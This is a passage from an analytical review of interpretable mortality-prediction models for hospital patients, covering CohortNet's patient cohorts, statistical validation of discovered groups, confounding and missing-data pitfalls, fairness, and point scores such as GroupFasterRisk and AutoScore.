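Here h is the vector that summarises the patient's own data, g is the combined vector from the patient's cohorts, w_p and w_c are learned weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total from log-odds to a probability.

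The cohort term splits exactly into contributions from each measurement i and each cohort q:

w_c · g = Σ_i Σ_q w_c,i · β_i,q (W · C_i,q)

C_i,q is the cohort's vector, β_i,q is its attention weight, and W is a learned matrix. Cai and colleagues call the total a "calibration score", meaning an adjustment to the prediction, not a measure of calibration in the usual sense.

### How Patient A's risk rises from 47% to 61%

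A risk of 47% is −0.12 on the log-odds scale, and 61% is 0.45. If both figures come from the same fitted model, Patient A's cohort term is about 0.57, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.76. The same shift would raise a 5% risk to only 8.5%.

The paper attributes the 47% to the first module alone, which could mean either the full model without its cohort term or the separately trained version that has no cohorts. If it means the separately trained version, the difference between the two predictions would also reflect differences in training, and 0.57 would not be the cohort term.

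Cai and colleagues plot how much each measurement contributes to Patient A's risk. Respiratory rate and urea nitrogen raise the risk most, and peak inspiratory pressure lowers it. The numbers below are invented, but they have the same signs as the plotted contributions. They leave out the other 60 measurements.

| Part of the calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Patient's own data and the constant | −0.12 |
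| Respiratory rate cohorts | +0.35 |
| Urea nitrogen cohorts | +0.30 |
| Peak inspiratory pressure cohorts | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.45, or 61% |

The 0.35 for respiratory rate would split again among the four cohorts in Patient A's list, perhaps as 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and −0.02. In the paper, the cohort with the highest death rate contributes the most, and the cohort of patients with normal readings has a slightly negative effect.

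A positive contribution does not necessarily mean that a cohort makes Patient A riskier than other patients. Training sets the constant and the cohort term together, so the cohort term need not average zero. If it averaged 0.4 across all patients, Patient A's 0.57 would be only 0.17 above average. A display for doctors would need to show contributions relative to that average.

#### Checking the four cohorts

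The published table gives each pattern as a list of states, with arrows for high and low values and a dash for normal ones:

| Pattern as printed | Frequency | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate S3 ↑, urea nitrogen S2 ↑, carbon dioxide S7 ↑ | 472 | 125 | 36.8% |
| Respiratory rate S3 ↑, ALT S3 ↓, AST S2 ↓ | 12,519 | 2,188 | 29.3% |
| Respiratory rate S3 ↑, bicarbonate S3 ↑, carbon dioxide S7 ↑ | 2,909 | 1,019 | 16.0% |
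| Respiratory rate S2 –, heart rate S7 –, bicarbonate S2 – | 35,753 | 12,858 | 12.1% |

Frequency appears to count matching time steps. If so, members of the first cohort matched it for fewer than four steps on average in the 48 hours. Patient A matched it in hour 34.

The upward arrows for respiratory rate contradict the text, which describes S3 as a state with lower values. The text is probably right, because its account of the third cohort as respiratory acidosis depends on slow breathing. But doctors are also familiar with fast breathing alongside high carbon dioxide and high bicarbonate, for example in people with chronic lung disease who are struggling to breathe. Since a doctor could explain the pattern in either direction, a good explanation is weak evidence that the label is correct.

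The second cohort has a similar problem. Liver damage usually raises the liver enzymes ALT and AST, but the arrows point down. The paper also expands ALT as "alkaline phosphate", although the abbreviation normally stands for alanine aminotransferase. This cohort accounts for about 640 deaths, compared with 46 in the first, so a hospital would want to know which test it involves and which direction is dangerous.

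It is also unclear which patients the table counts. Cai and colleagues write that the largest cohort includes almost two-thirds of their training patients. If the table comes from MIMIC-III, as its size suggests, that cohort's count of 12,858 is 76% of the training admissions and 61% of all admissions. If the table counts all admissions, its death rates include test patients. If the model also used these counts, the accuracy results would be too favourable.

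### How much the cohorts add to accuracy

Cai and colleagues compared CohortNet with nine other neural networks, including GRASP and PPN. They used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. CohortNet had the highest AUPRC on all three:

| Records | Task | Admissions | Measurements | Gain in AUPRC over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 21,139 | 63 | 3.5% |
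| MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital | 35,122 | 70 | 2.8% |
| eICU | 25 diagnoses | 41,547 | 67 | 4.1% |

These gains are modest, and the paper does not specify whether the percentages are relative or absolute. From a starting AUPRC of about 0.55, typical of the MIMIC-III results, a 3.5% gain would be about 0.02 if relative and 0.035 if absolute. The MIMIC-III test set has only about 2,100 admissions, so a hospital should want to see a difference of this size hold up over several random splits.

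CohortNet's gain comes partly from the separate channels and partly from the cohorts. A version with only the first module already beat all nine comparison models, and adding cohorts raised accuracy further. Another version, which used K-Means to cluster whole patients, much as GRASP does, improved accuracy only marginally over the first module alone. That version and the full CohortNet share the same first module, so comparing them gives the best evidence for building groups from individual measurements.

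None of the versions predicts from cohorts alone, which would mean dropping the patient's own vector from the final equation and leaving σ(b + w_c · g). If that version were nearly as accurate as the full model, a hospital could do without the patient's vector, which is the least readable part. A stricter test would also replace each cohort's vector with the two figures a doctor sees, its death rate and number of patients. Without either test, CohortNet's accuracy shows that cohorts can improve an opaque model, but it doesn't show that a list of cohorts could replace one.

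The nine comparison models also include no point score, rule list or ensemble of trees. RETAIN, a network designed partly for interpretability, performed worst. Cai and colleagues attribute this to its designers favouring interpretability over performance. This result for one design does not establish that readable models are generally less accurate.

### How much of CohortNet a doctor could read

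The cohort term is split into contributions that add up exactly to the quantity the model uses, so this part of the explanation is faithful by construction, whereas an explanation added afterwards is not guaranteed to be. The patient's own vector is not split this way. For Patient A, a doctor could see which cohorts raised the estimate from 47% to 61% but not why it started at 47%.

Even the exact contributions are hard to interpret. A cohort's contribution depends on its vector, which includes its members' average hidden vector and death rate. It also depends on the attention weight, which varies with the patient's recent readings and the other cohorts the patient matches. Two patients in the same cohort can therefore receive different adjustments from it, and neither adjustment can be calculated from the 36.8% on the screen alone.

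The patterns are also less explicit than they look. In CohortNet, "low respiratory rate" means that the merged vector lies nearest a particular centre, rather than that the rate is below a stated number, as it would in an ordinary rule. That vector also reflects trends and other measurements. Cai and colleagues report that two respiratory-rate states, S4 and S7, have similar average values, but S4 occurs with two particular states of blood pH and S7 never does. A nurse who counts 22 breaths a minute could not tell which of the two states applies without running the network.

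A doctor can still usefully check whether Patient A is breathing slowly, but that cannot confirm that Patient A belongs in the cohort, because another patient with the same three readings might fall into different states. To make a tool that staff can verify at the bedside, a hospital could replace each learned state with a fixed range and measure the loss in accuracy. The paper does not include that experiment.

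States that represent missing measurements need particular care. A test is often missing because a doctor saw no reason to order it, so a cohort defined by a missing test may reflect how one hospital practises medicine. The cohort's death rate could change when the hospital revises its testing policy, even if patients are no healthier or sicker.

The number of cohorts is also an obstacle. The paper's chart of cohort counts has an axis marked at 200,000, far more than any panel of clinicians could review. A hospital could limit the review to cohorts that often make large contributions. Cai and colleagues leave clinician validation for future work. Their discussion of Patient A covers only four cohorts for one measurement, and those four may be easier to interpret than most.

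### NeuralCohort and groups without explicit patterns

Some of the same researchers later built *NeuralCohort* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses patient groups to improve prediction without defining them by explicit patterns. Its forerunner, CORE, was introduced in *Towards Cohort Intelligence* (Liu, Yip and colleagues, 2023). CORE measures how similar two patients are by the overlap between their diagnosis codes, using Jaccard similarity. *NeuralCohort* refines this measure by counting how often each code recurs and giving less weight to codes that last appeared long ago.

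NeuralCohort trains a network on this measure. For each patient, it takes the five most similar patients and five random others, and learns vectors that place the similar ones close together. It then sorts all the patients into about 1,100 clusters, with each patient in exactly one. A hospital can attach the system to an existing model, called the backbone. NeuralCohort supplements the backbone's vector for each patient with information about other patients in the same cluster and how that cluster differs from the rest.

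Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 8.1% in AUROC. The largest was an absolute gain, from 0.590 to 0.671, in predicting whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than seven days. It came from the MIMIC-III dataset with ClinicalBERT, a backbone that reads medical notes. AUROC rose in all 16 combinations of dataset, task and backbone tested, by a median of about 0.025.

A weak model gained the most. On the same task and dataset, Med2Vec, a backbone that reads medical codes, had an AUROC of 0.894 without cohorts and 0.906 with NeuralCohort. A hospital would therefore gain far more from choosing the better backbone than from adding cohorts to the worse one.

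Hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict the length of the current stay may rely on information that a doctor would not yet have. CohortNet uses readings from the first 48 hours, which is closer to what a ward could do.

Other ways of using information from similar patients often did not improve predictions in these tests. Adding GRASP to ClinicalBERT lowered AUROC for readmission within 30 days from 0.651 to 0.617 on MIMIC-III, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.641 on MIMIC-IV. Groups based on sex, age, diabetes or hypertension made almost no difference to ClinicalBERT or made it slightly worse. Each grouping used only one criterion, so the result is little evidence about patterns that combine three measurements. Liu and colleagues did not include CohortNet in the comparison.

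#### Describing a group after forming it

Liu and colleagues used t-tests, a standard statistical comparison of averages, to find diagnoses that distinguish four of their clusters. The distinctive diagnoses in one cluster are heart failure, arrhythmia, chronic heart disease and angina. In another, they are chronic kidney disease, influenza, thyroiditis and lung insufficiency. These diagnoses are more common in their cluster, but not every member has them. A patient can belong to the first cluster without having heart failure, so a doctor cannot use the list to check whether a patient is in the right group.

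As further evidence of interpretability, Liu and colleagues report a higher Calinski-Harabasz score, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. With ClinicalBERT, the score rose from 57.6 to 80.3. This means the clusters are better separated in the network's vector space, but not necessarily that a person could understand them.

*Glyph* (2026) uses a language model to describe learned groups. The model receives radiology reports, laboratory histories or both from members of a group, along with records from random patients outside it. It must write one specific description that covers as many members as possible without also fitting many outsiders. *Glyph* then uses another prompt to test the description's accuracy, an important safeguard because a fluent description can easily be wrong. Even an accurate description summarizes the group rather than stating the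 rule that put patients in it.

### Later work and the missing clinical test

Most of the follow-up work has come from the same team at the National University of Singapore. In *Exploiting Negative Samples*, Zheng (2024) looked for cohorts in records from Singapore's National University Hospital, using density-based clustering, which treats crowded regions of a vector space as groups. The results agreed with existing medical knowledge. This is a reassuring test of whether the groups are plausible, but it doesn't test whether they help doctors.

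*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which the cohort is the main output and the risk score is a by-product. For example, the display might show that 78% of 412 earlier patients in a cohort developed the outcome within 48 hours. A doctor could narrow the cohort to patients with stage 3 kidney disease or worse, and the system would recalculate the rate about as quickly as a database query. If too few similar patients remained, it would refer the case to a clinician.

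This design would give doctors more control than CohortNet does, but its definition of a cohort is looser. Under Zheng's definition, patients can belong to a cohort with some probability, and a cohort can be a learned category or a typical case as long as it has an interpretable label. Such a cohort doesn't need an explicit pattern, so a hospital adopting the design would have to require one separately.

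The proposal includes case studies but no experimental results for the full framework. One of its five hypotheses is that clinicians who see a cohort and its outcomes will be more confident, and better at deciding when to refer or defer, than those who see only a score. Zheng suggests testing this in a randomised study where both groups of clinicians see the same cases and the same underlying predictions. CohortNet has not been tested this way. Its code is public, so another hospital could at least repeat the accuracy experiments and add the missing version that predicts from cohorts alone.

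## Checking that a discovered group is real, stable and safe to act on

A pattern search can find groups with unusually high death rates even when every patient in the records had the same risk. A hospital therefore needs to check each group before doctors see it, starting with whether chance could explain its death rate.

### Chance and the size of the search

Patient A's highest-risk match is the group of 125 earlier patients with slow breathing, high urea nitrogen and high carbon dioxide, of whom 46 died. Another 125 patients with the same pattern would probably not die at exactly the same rate of 36.8%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

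[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 46 deaths in 125 patients, the interval is 29% to 46%. The second group in Patient A's list, with 2,188 patients and a death rate of 29.3%, has an interval of 27% to 31%, so a doctor can't be sure that the first pattern is more dangerous than the second.

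Both intervals assume that the groups were chosen without looking at who died. Suppose a program examines 10,000 separate groups of 125 patients, and the true death rate is 13% in each. About 16 patients die in a typical group, but the group with the most deaths will usually have about 32, or 26%. Its interval of 19% to 34% excludes the true rate, and a program that ranks groups by death rate will put it first.

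The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of patterns searched. With 13.6 million possible patterns of three measurements, the threshold becomes about 0.000000004. Patient A's group would pass this test, because if its true death rate were 13%, the chance of 46 or more deaths would be about 1 in 70 billion. The group is almost certainly riskier than average, although 36.8% may still overstate its risk.

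The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when patterns overlap, because the tests partly repeat one another. An analyst can instead shuffle the outcomes among the patients, rerun the whole search and record the best score, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. A real group should score higher than the best group from at least 95% of the shuffles.

These corrections test whether a group differs from the average, but a doctor also needs an unbiased estimate of the group's death rate. The usual solution is held-out estimation, finding patterns in one set of patients and counting outcomes in another. La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Application of concise machine learning*, did this for a six-feature rule that identifies treatment-resistant high blood pressure. Using 899 training patients, they set the cut-off so that 70% of flagged patients would have the condition, and the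 figure was also 70% in the held-out data.

Small groups leave too few held-out patients to estimate risk precisely. Cai and colleagues' test set is one-eighth the size of their training set, so a pattern with 125 training patients would have about 16 test patients. If six of those 16 died, the 95% confidence interval for the group's death rate would run from 18% to 61%. A hospital with groups this small would do better to wait for new patients or pool its records with other hospitals.

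### Whether the same groups come back

A group can pass these tests and still depend on chance features of one dataset. An analyst can check for this by rerunning the search on many random resamples of the patients. For a pattern cohort, the analyst then calculates the share of runs that find the pattern again, counting near-copies such as BRP-GABLE's overlapping haemoglobin rules as matches.

The adjusted Rand index is a common measure of how well two clusterings of the same patients agree. For every pair of patients, it checks whether each clustering puts them together or apart. Identical clusterings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. *Identification and validation of early vital sign trajectory subphenotypes for risk stratification* used the index on four groups of patients with sepsis and liver injury. The average over resamples was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for three groups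 and 0.78 for two. The paper therefore treats its four groups as exploratory.

Repeating the clustering at other hospitals is a harder test. The SENECA study (2019) used K-means on 29 variables to divide emergency patients with sepsis into four groups, named α, β, γ and δ. In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) repeated the clustering on 48,246 patient encounters in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo, and compared each local grouping with the one that SENECA's original cluster centres would produce.

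The adjusted Rand index was only 0.21 to 0.27. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.32 to 0.40. If the four groups were equal in size, those kappas would mean that about half of the patients stayed in the corresponding group. Death rates within 28 days also differed:

| Group | SENECA | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| β | 5% | 13% | 14% | 19% |
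| γ | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| δ | 32% | 33% | 21% | 44% |

Yoon and colleagues describe the local figures as rates for SENECA's groups but label them with local group numbers, so the columns may not cover exactly the same groups. Even so, an Oxford hospital that displayed SENECA's 5% rate for group β could badly mislead its doctors. Gaps in the data may explain part of the disagreement, since 12 of SENECA's 29 variables were missing for more than half of its patients.

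Some groupings reproduce much better. Researchers have repeatedly used blood proteins and clinical measurements to divide critically ill patients into a hyperinflammatory and a hypoinflammatory group. *Mortality and Causative Pathogens of Sepsis Differ by Molecular Phenotype* found two similar groups among 1,485 Dutch intensive-care patients, and an earlier classifier distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.929. *Identifying early blood glucose trajectories in sepsis linked to distinct long-term outcomes* recovered its five glucose groups in 10,874 patients from MIMIC-IV. This is weaker evidence, because K-means usually divides a single measurement into low, middle and high groups in any dataset.

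Group membership can also be unstable over time. Boussina, Wardi and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation*, divided 11,519 emergency patients with sepsis into four groups and found that 44.9% changed group between the third and sixth hours. *Temporal robustness of biomarker-based classification algorithms for sepsis* (2025) reports that, among 345 intensive-care patients, about a third of a patient's fellow group members changed every eight hours. Some of these patients had presumably got better or worse, so a change of group isn't necessarily an error. But a death rate calculated for a patient's group at hour 3 may no longer apply to that patient at hour 6.

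All of these groups are clusters, and their boundaries move when the data change. A pattern with fixed cut-offs selects patients by the same rule at every hospital, which removes one source of instability. The death rate among those patients can still differ between hospitals, so each hospital should recalculate it. CohortNet benefits less from this because its "low" and "high" states are themselves clusters.

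### Asthma and the effect of treatment

Some misleading patterns are stable. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

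The association was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A doctor who followed the rule could have sent them home without that treatment. More data from hospitals with the same policy would only have confirmed the association.

Anybody with medical training could see that the rule was dangerous. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules, but the team assumed the networks had learned the same association. The researchers knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they could not find out which other associations needed correcting. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could read the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

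The rules had not revealed every problem. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the original program had learned no rule about chest pain, so nobody could have found that problem by reading its rules.

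The model also could not explain the associations it exposed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain also received earlier and more aggressive care, but did not test this. For asthma, Caruana (2017) gives a second reason, that asthmatic patients often seek care sooner. The distinction matters because a patient sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but keep the benefit of arriving early.

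An expert must also judge how far to correct the asthma term, because the records cannot show this. The expert can set the term to zero or redraw it to raise the risk, but the right correction depends on how often asthmatic patients die without intensive care, and few of them went without it. Retraining the model without the asthma feature might not work either, because wheezing and other features could partly take its place.

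Adding treatment as an input does not easily solve the problem. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that a model must handle a feature differently if it lies on the path between another feature and the outcome. Here, asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths. The treatment also has not happened yet when the doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient.

#### Asking clinicians before showing them the death rates

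Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, developed a systematic way to look for such problems. They used RuleFit to derive 126 rules from 24,508 intensive-care cases in MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital. Fifteen clinicians then judged whether patients matching each rule were at higher or lower risk than average, without seeing how many had died. They took an average of 41 minutes to judge all the rules. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and by actual death rates, then investigated the largest differences between the two rankings.

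One disputed rule covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, who died less often than the clinicians expected. The database listed intubated patients, whose responsiveness nobody could assess, with the lowest possible score. Of the patients who scored below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients.

In other cases, the clinicians appear to have been wrong, overestimating the danger of being over 80 and underestimating the danger of high urea nitrogen. A surprising rule is therefore worth investigating, and deleting it automatically could remove useful information.

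Dropping the most disputed rules reduced accuracy on test patients from the original dataset but improved it on a recoded version of the data and on new patients from the next four years. Keeping only the 53 least disputed rules made accuracy worse again. At the pace clinicians reviewed these rules, reviewing 1,000 groups would take each clinician about five and a half hours.

### What a missing test records

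A missing test result can reflect a doctor's impression of the patient. In the pneumonia records, a urea nitrogen value of 0 meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model assigned these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients and was never recorded as a value between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered every normal heart rate as 0.

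Filling in missing values can hide this information without removing it. In Gennatas and colleagues' data, 54% of patients had no value for the oxygen ratio, which compares oxygen in the blood with oxygen in the air a patient breathes. A higher ratio is normally better. The researchers filled in the missing values with the average, 332.6, and RuleFit then produced two rules with cut-offs just above it, at 336.7 and 342.3.

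These rules covered only patients with real measurements, most of whom were intubated, so even a healthy oxygen ratio was a sign that a patient was on a ventilator. Among patients with a ratio above 336.7, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the rest. The clinicians had rated these patients as lower risk because they considered what the ratio meant for the lungs but overlooked which patients get the test.

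In the sepsis groups found by Boussina and colleagues, staff measured lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, in 36% of patients in the group with the lowest death rate and 97% in the group with the highest. The researchers report that missing data do not fully account for the groups, but a hospital with a different testing policy might sort the same patients differently.

Suppose 600 patients have a lactate test and 60 of them die, while 400 go untested and 8 of them die. The death rate is 10% in the tested group and 2% in the untested group. If the hospital starts testing everybody, the tested group's death rate will fall to 6.8% (68 deaths among 1,000 patients), although nobody's health has changed.

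CohortNet at least gives missing measurements a separate state, so doctors can see the gap. A display should label that state "not measured" and show when the hospital last recalculated the death rate. It should also warn doctors not to treat an untested patient as safe, because the 2% rate in the example depends on earlier doctors having correctly decided that those patients did not need the test.

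### Patients who match several groups

Patient A belongs to four groups, with death rates from 12.1% to 36.8%. All four rates could be accurate, because each describes a different group of people. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

van Amstel, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis*, show how much the choice can matter. They sorted 522 Dutch intensive-care patients using four published schemes, including SENECA's. The schemes agreed poorly, with an association between 0.086 and 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among patients with the same labels under three of the schemes, hospital mortality ranged from 8% to 46% depending on the fourth label.

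The narrowest possible group, which this seems to favour, often has too few patients for a precise estimate of the death rate. Only 17 of the 64 combinations of labels had at least ten patients, and those 17 had a median of 20 patients. If nine of 20 patients died, the interval for the death rate would run from 26% to 66%.

Other methods use several groups at once, with very different results for Patient A:

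| Method | Estimated risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the smallest group | 36.8% | Wide interval, and the other groups count for nothing |
| Pull the smallest group's rate towards the average | 30% | Somebody must decide how far |
| Average the four rates | 24% | A broad, uninformative group counts as much as a specific one |
| Weight the four rates by group size | 15% | The 12,858 patients with normal readings dominate |
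| CohortNet's learned weights and the patient's own data | 61% | A doctor cannot reproduce the calculation |

The second method, shrinkage, adds m imaginary patients who die at the average rate, so the estimate becomes (deaths + m × average rate)/(patients + m). With 50 imaginary patients and an average rate of 13%, the 125-patient group has an estimated risk of 30%. A group of ten with five deaths would fall from 50% to 19%. An analyst can choose m by testing which value best predicts deaths in held-out patients. Shrinkage makes flukes less likely to mislead doctors, but it also gives too low an estimate for a small group whose risk really is high.

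An average of death rates can never exceed the highest rate in the list, even when two problems together are more dangerous than either alone. RuleFit's weights can represent this added danger, but their total does not match any group's death rate. A rule list avoids combining rates, but its answer depends on the order of the rules.

Hospitals could also show all the matching groups and leave the doctor to combine them. In that case, the screen should at least show how many patients the groups share.

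### Errors that affect some people more than others

An accurate death rate for a whole group can be wrong for some of its members. Suppose that 119 of the 1,019 patients with slow breathing, high bicarbonate and high carbon dioxide are from an ethnic minority, and that 28 of those 119 died. Their death rate would be 23.5% (interval 17% to 32%), compared with 15% among the other 900. A screen showing the group's overall rate of 16% for everybody would understate the minority patients' risk, and at a decision threshold of 20% it would not prompt staff to act for any of them.

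A hospital can calculate death rates separately by sex, age and ethnicity within each large group. It should also compare how many deaths the tool as a whole misses, and how many false alarms it raises, in each of these populations. Cai and colleagues report CohortNet's accuracy only for all patients together.

Inaccurate records can cause such differences. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) examines coma scores for heavily sedated patients, whom staff often cannot assess. Some staff enter the minimum score of 3, which indicates a deep coma, and others enter the maximum of 15, which indicates full responsiveness. Intensive-care units may differ in which score they enter, so two similar patients could match opposite patterns. If those units serve different communities, one community will get more false alarms and the other more missed warnings.

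A higher death rate in one population can also reflect late or inadequate treatment. Showing doctors that population's rate separately would make the estimate more accurate, but doctors could not tell from it whether the patients were sicker or had received worse care. As with asthma, the hospital would have to investigate how it had treated them.

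## Measuring whether readable models are as accurate as opaque ones

Patient groups that pass all these checks may still predict deaths less accurately than an opaque model. On MIMIC-III, the neural networks that Cai and colleagues tested had a typical AUPRC of about 0.55, while the best of Zhu and colleagues' point scores reached 0.443. But this gap could arise because the neural networks used 48 hours of readings and the point scores used 24, or because the two teams selected different patients from the database.

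### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, every model gets the same patients, measurements and hours of data, and researchers put similar effort into tuning any settings it has, such as the number of trees in an ensemble. A carefully tuned model will often outperform one left on its default settings, and researchers with a new method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the alternatives.

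The test patients should come from another hospital or, failing that, from a later period. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* (Knight, Ho and colleagues, 2020) applied existing scores to patients in British hospitals in May and June 2020. The Xie score's AUROC was 0.98 among the patients its developers studied, but 0.73 among the British patients. The AUROC of another score, COVID-GRAM, fell from 0.88 to 0.71.

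A comparison should also cover calibration and net benefit at the threshold the hospital would use, because AUROC reflects neither.

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that study quality strongly affected the results. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability, so people can read it if it has few variables. The review collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. Machine learning had no average advantage in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, but it did better in the 137 with a high risk. Most of the studies did not address calibration. The review is too old to show how well the best opaque models perform now, but its warning about study quality still applies.

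### How GroupFasterRisk builds a point score

Zhu and colleagues' 15-variable card came from GroupFasterRisk, a program that chooses the variables, cut-offs and points together. Analysts made many of these choices by hand for older scores such as SAPS II and APACHE.

The program starts with 49 candidate variables, mostly the lowest and highest values of vital signs and laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. It turns each variable into yes-or-no conditions, such as "lowest systolic blood pressure is 48 or less", and uses separate indicators for missing values. It then looks for the points that minimise:

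sum over all patients of log(1 + e^(−y(w · x + w₀)/m))

Here x records which conditions a patient meets, w holds the points for each condition, and w₀ is a constant. The outcome y is 1 for a patient who died and −1 for a survivor. The sum is small when patients who died have high totals and survivors have low ones. All points must be whole numbers, and the user limits both the number of conditions with points and the number of variables those conditions come from.

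The scaling number m makes whole-number points accurate enough to use. Weights of 0.37 and 0.52 would round to 0 and 1, which badly distorts them. Multiplied by 20, they become 7.4 and 10.4, and rounding to 7 and 10 changes them only slightly. On the 15-variable card, about six extra points double the odds of death.

No known method reliably finds the best whole-number solution in a reasonable time for problems this large, so the program looks for a good one. It first finds an accurate model with decimal weights. It then swaps conditions in and out to create a pool of models that fit almost equally well. Finally, it rounds the weights one at a time to the whole number that best preserves accuracy, which is not always the nearest. With 30,238 patients, this takes at most two hours on a laptop.

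A user can also require the risk to only rise or only fall as a variable increases. Without this constraint, the program gave patients with the lowest Glasgow Coma Scale score, 3, a lower risk than those with a score of 6. This may be because of intubated patients, whose scores misled the clinicians in Gennatas and colleagues' study. Adding such constraints raised the 15-variable score's AUROC on eICU from 0.857 to 0.859.

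### GroupFasterRisk against established scores

Zhu and colleagues trained their scores on MIMIC-III and compared them with scores that intensive-care units already use:

| Score | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU | AUPRC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.437 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 | 0.361 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.433 |
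| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.495 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 | 0.489 |

The 40-variable score does nearly as well as APACHE IVa with fewer than a third of the variables. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gives the patient who died the higher risk in about nine fewer pairs than APACHE IVa does. The team could not calculate APACHE IVa on MIMIC-III because the database lacks the required admission diagnoses.

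The eICU results are the fairer test because GroupFasterRisk was trained on other patients from the same hospital as the MIMIC-III test patients, an advantage the older scores did not have. The AUROC of its 15-variable score was 0.041 higher than that of SAPS II on MIMIC-III, but only 0.015 higher on eICU. Among African American patients, who made up 11% of the eICU sample, both scores had an AUROC of 0.846.

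All the scores with results on both databases ranked patients better on eICU, perhaps partly because of when the readings were taken. The MIMIC-III sample included only patients who stayed in intensive care for more than 24 hours, while the eICU sample included anyone who stayed more than four hours. The scores use the most extreme readings from the first day, so the score for a patient who died after ten hours would include readings taken shortly before death, which a doctor using the score at hour four would not have.

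Zhu and colleagues found that a 15-variable score was less accurate for patients with sepsis when it was trained only on such patients. Trained on the 3,505 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, the score had an AUROC of 0.720 for eICU patients with sepsis, compared with 0.783 when trained on all patients. The researchers attribute the difference to the small training set, which could easily also be a problem for cohorts of a few hundred patients defined by patterns.

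#### The calibration results

GroupFasterRisk also appears much better calibrated than competing scores. A common measure of calibration is the standardised mortality ratio, the number of deaths divided by the number the model predicted. For women in eICU, the ratio was 1.00 for GroupFasterRisk's 15-variable score, 0.80 for APACHE IVa and 0.53 for SAPS II, which predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred.

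But Zhu and colleagues first adjusted GroupFasterRisk's predictions using 2,000 of the roughly 109,000 eICU patients, and describe no such adjustment for the older scores. SAPS II dates from 1993, and survival has probably improved since then. A hospital could recalibrate SAPS II on its own patients just as easily, so this comparison mainly shows the value of recalibration. The adjustment has little effect on AUROC.

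#### The comparison with opaque models

Zhu and colleagues also trained several types of machine-learning models on all 49 variables in MIMIC-III. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had the highest AUROC and AUPRC. The team describes GroupFasterRisk as comparable in accuracy, although it used at most 82 parameters and the random forests used about a million. A hospital would still want to know how many decisions the remaining difference would change.

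A model with few parameters can still be impractical at the bedside. Few doctors would add up points for 40 variables by hand, although a computer could show the sum and let them check the points for any variable.

AutoScore, another program that builds readable point scores, sometimes had an AUROC below 0.5 in these tests, which is worse than guessing. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its cruder rounding. But AutoScore's developers had obtained an AUROC of 0.780 on data from the same hospital, so the way Zhu and colleagues ran the program may also have contributed.

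### Separating the model from its inputs

*AutoScore* (Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler procedure than GroupFasterRisk's. A random forest ranks the variables by how much they help prediction, and the user decides how many to keep. The program cuts each continuous measurement into up to five bands, usually at the 5th, 20th, 80th and 95th percentiles. It fits a logistic regression to the bands, divides the weights by the smallest one and rounds the results to give points. Clinicians can then move the cut-offs to more familiar values, and the program recalculates the points.

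The team tested AutoScore on 44,918 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, keeping a fifth of them for the final test. It also ran a random forest on the same nine variables as the shortest score, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its inputs:

| Model | Variables | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AutoScore | 9 | 0.780 |
| Random forest | The same 9 | 0.785 |
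| AutoScore | 12 | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 24 | 0.778 |
| Random forest | 24 | 0.809 |

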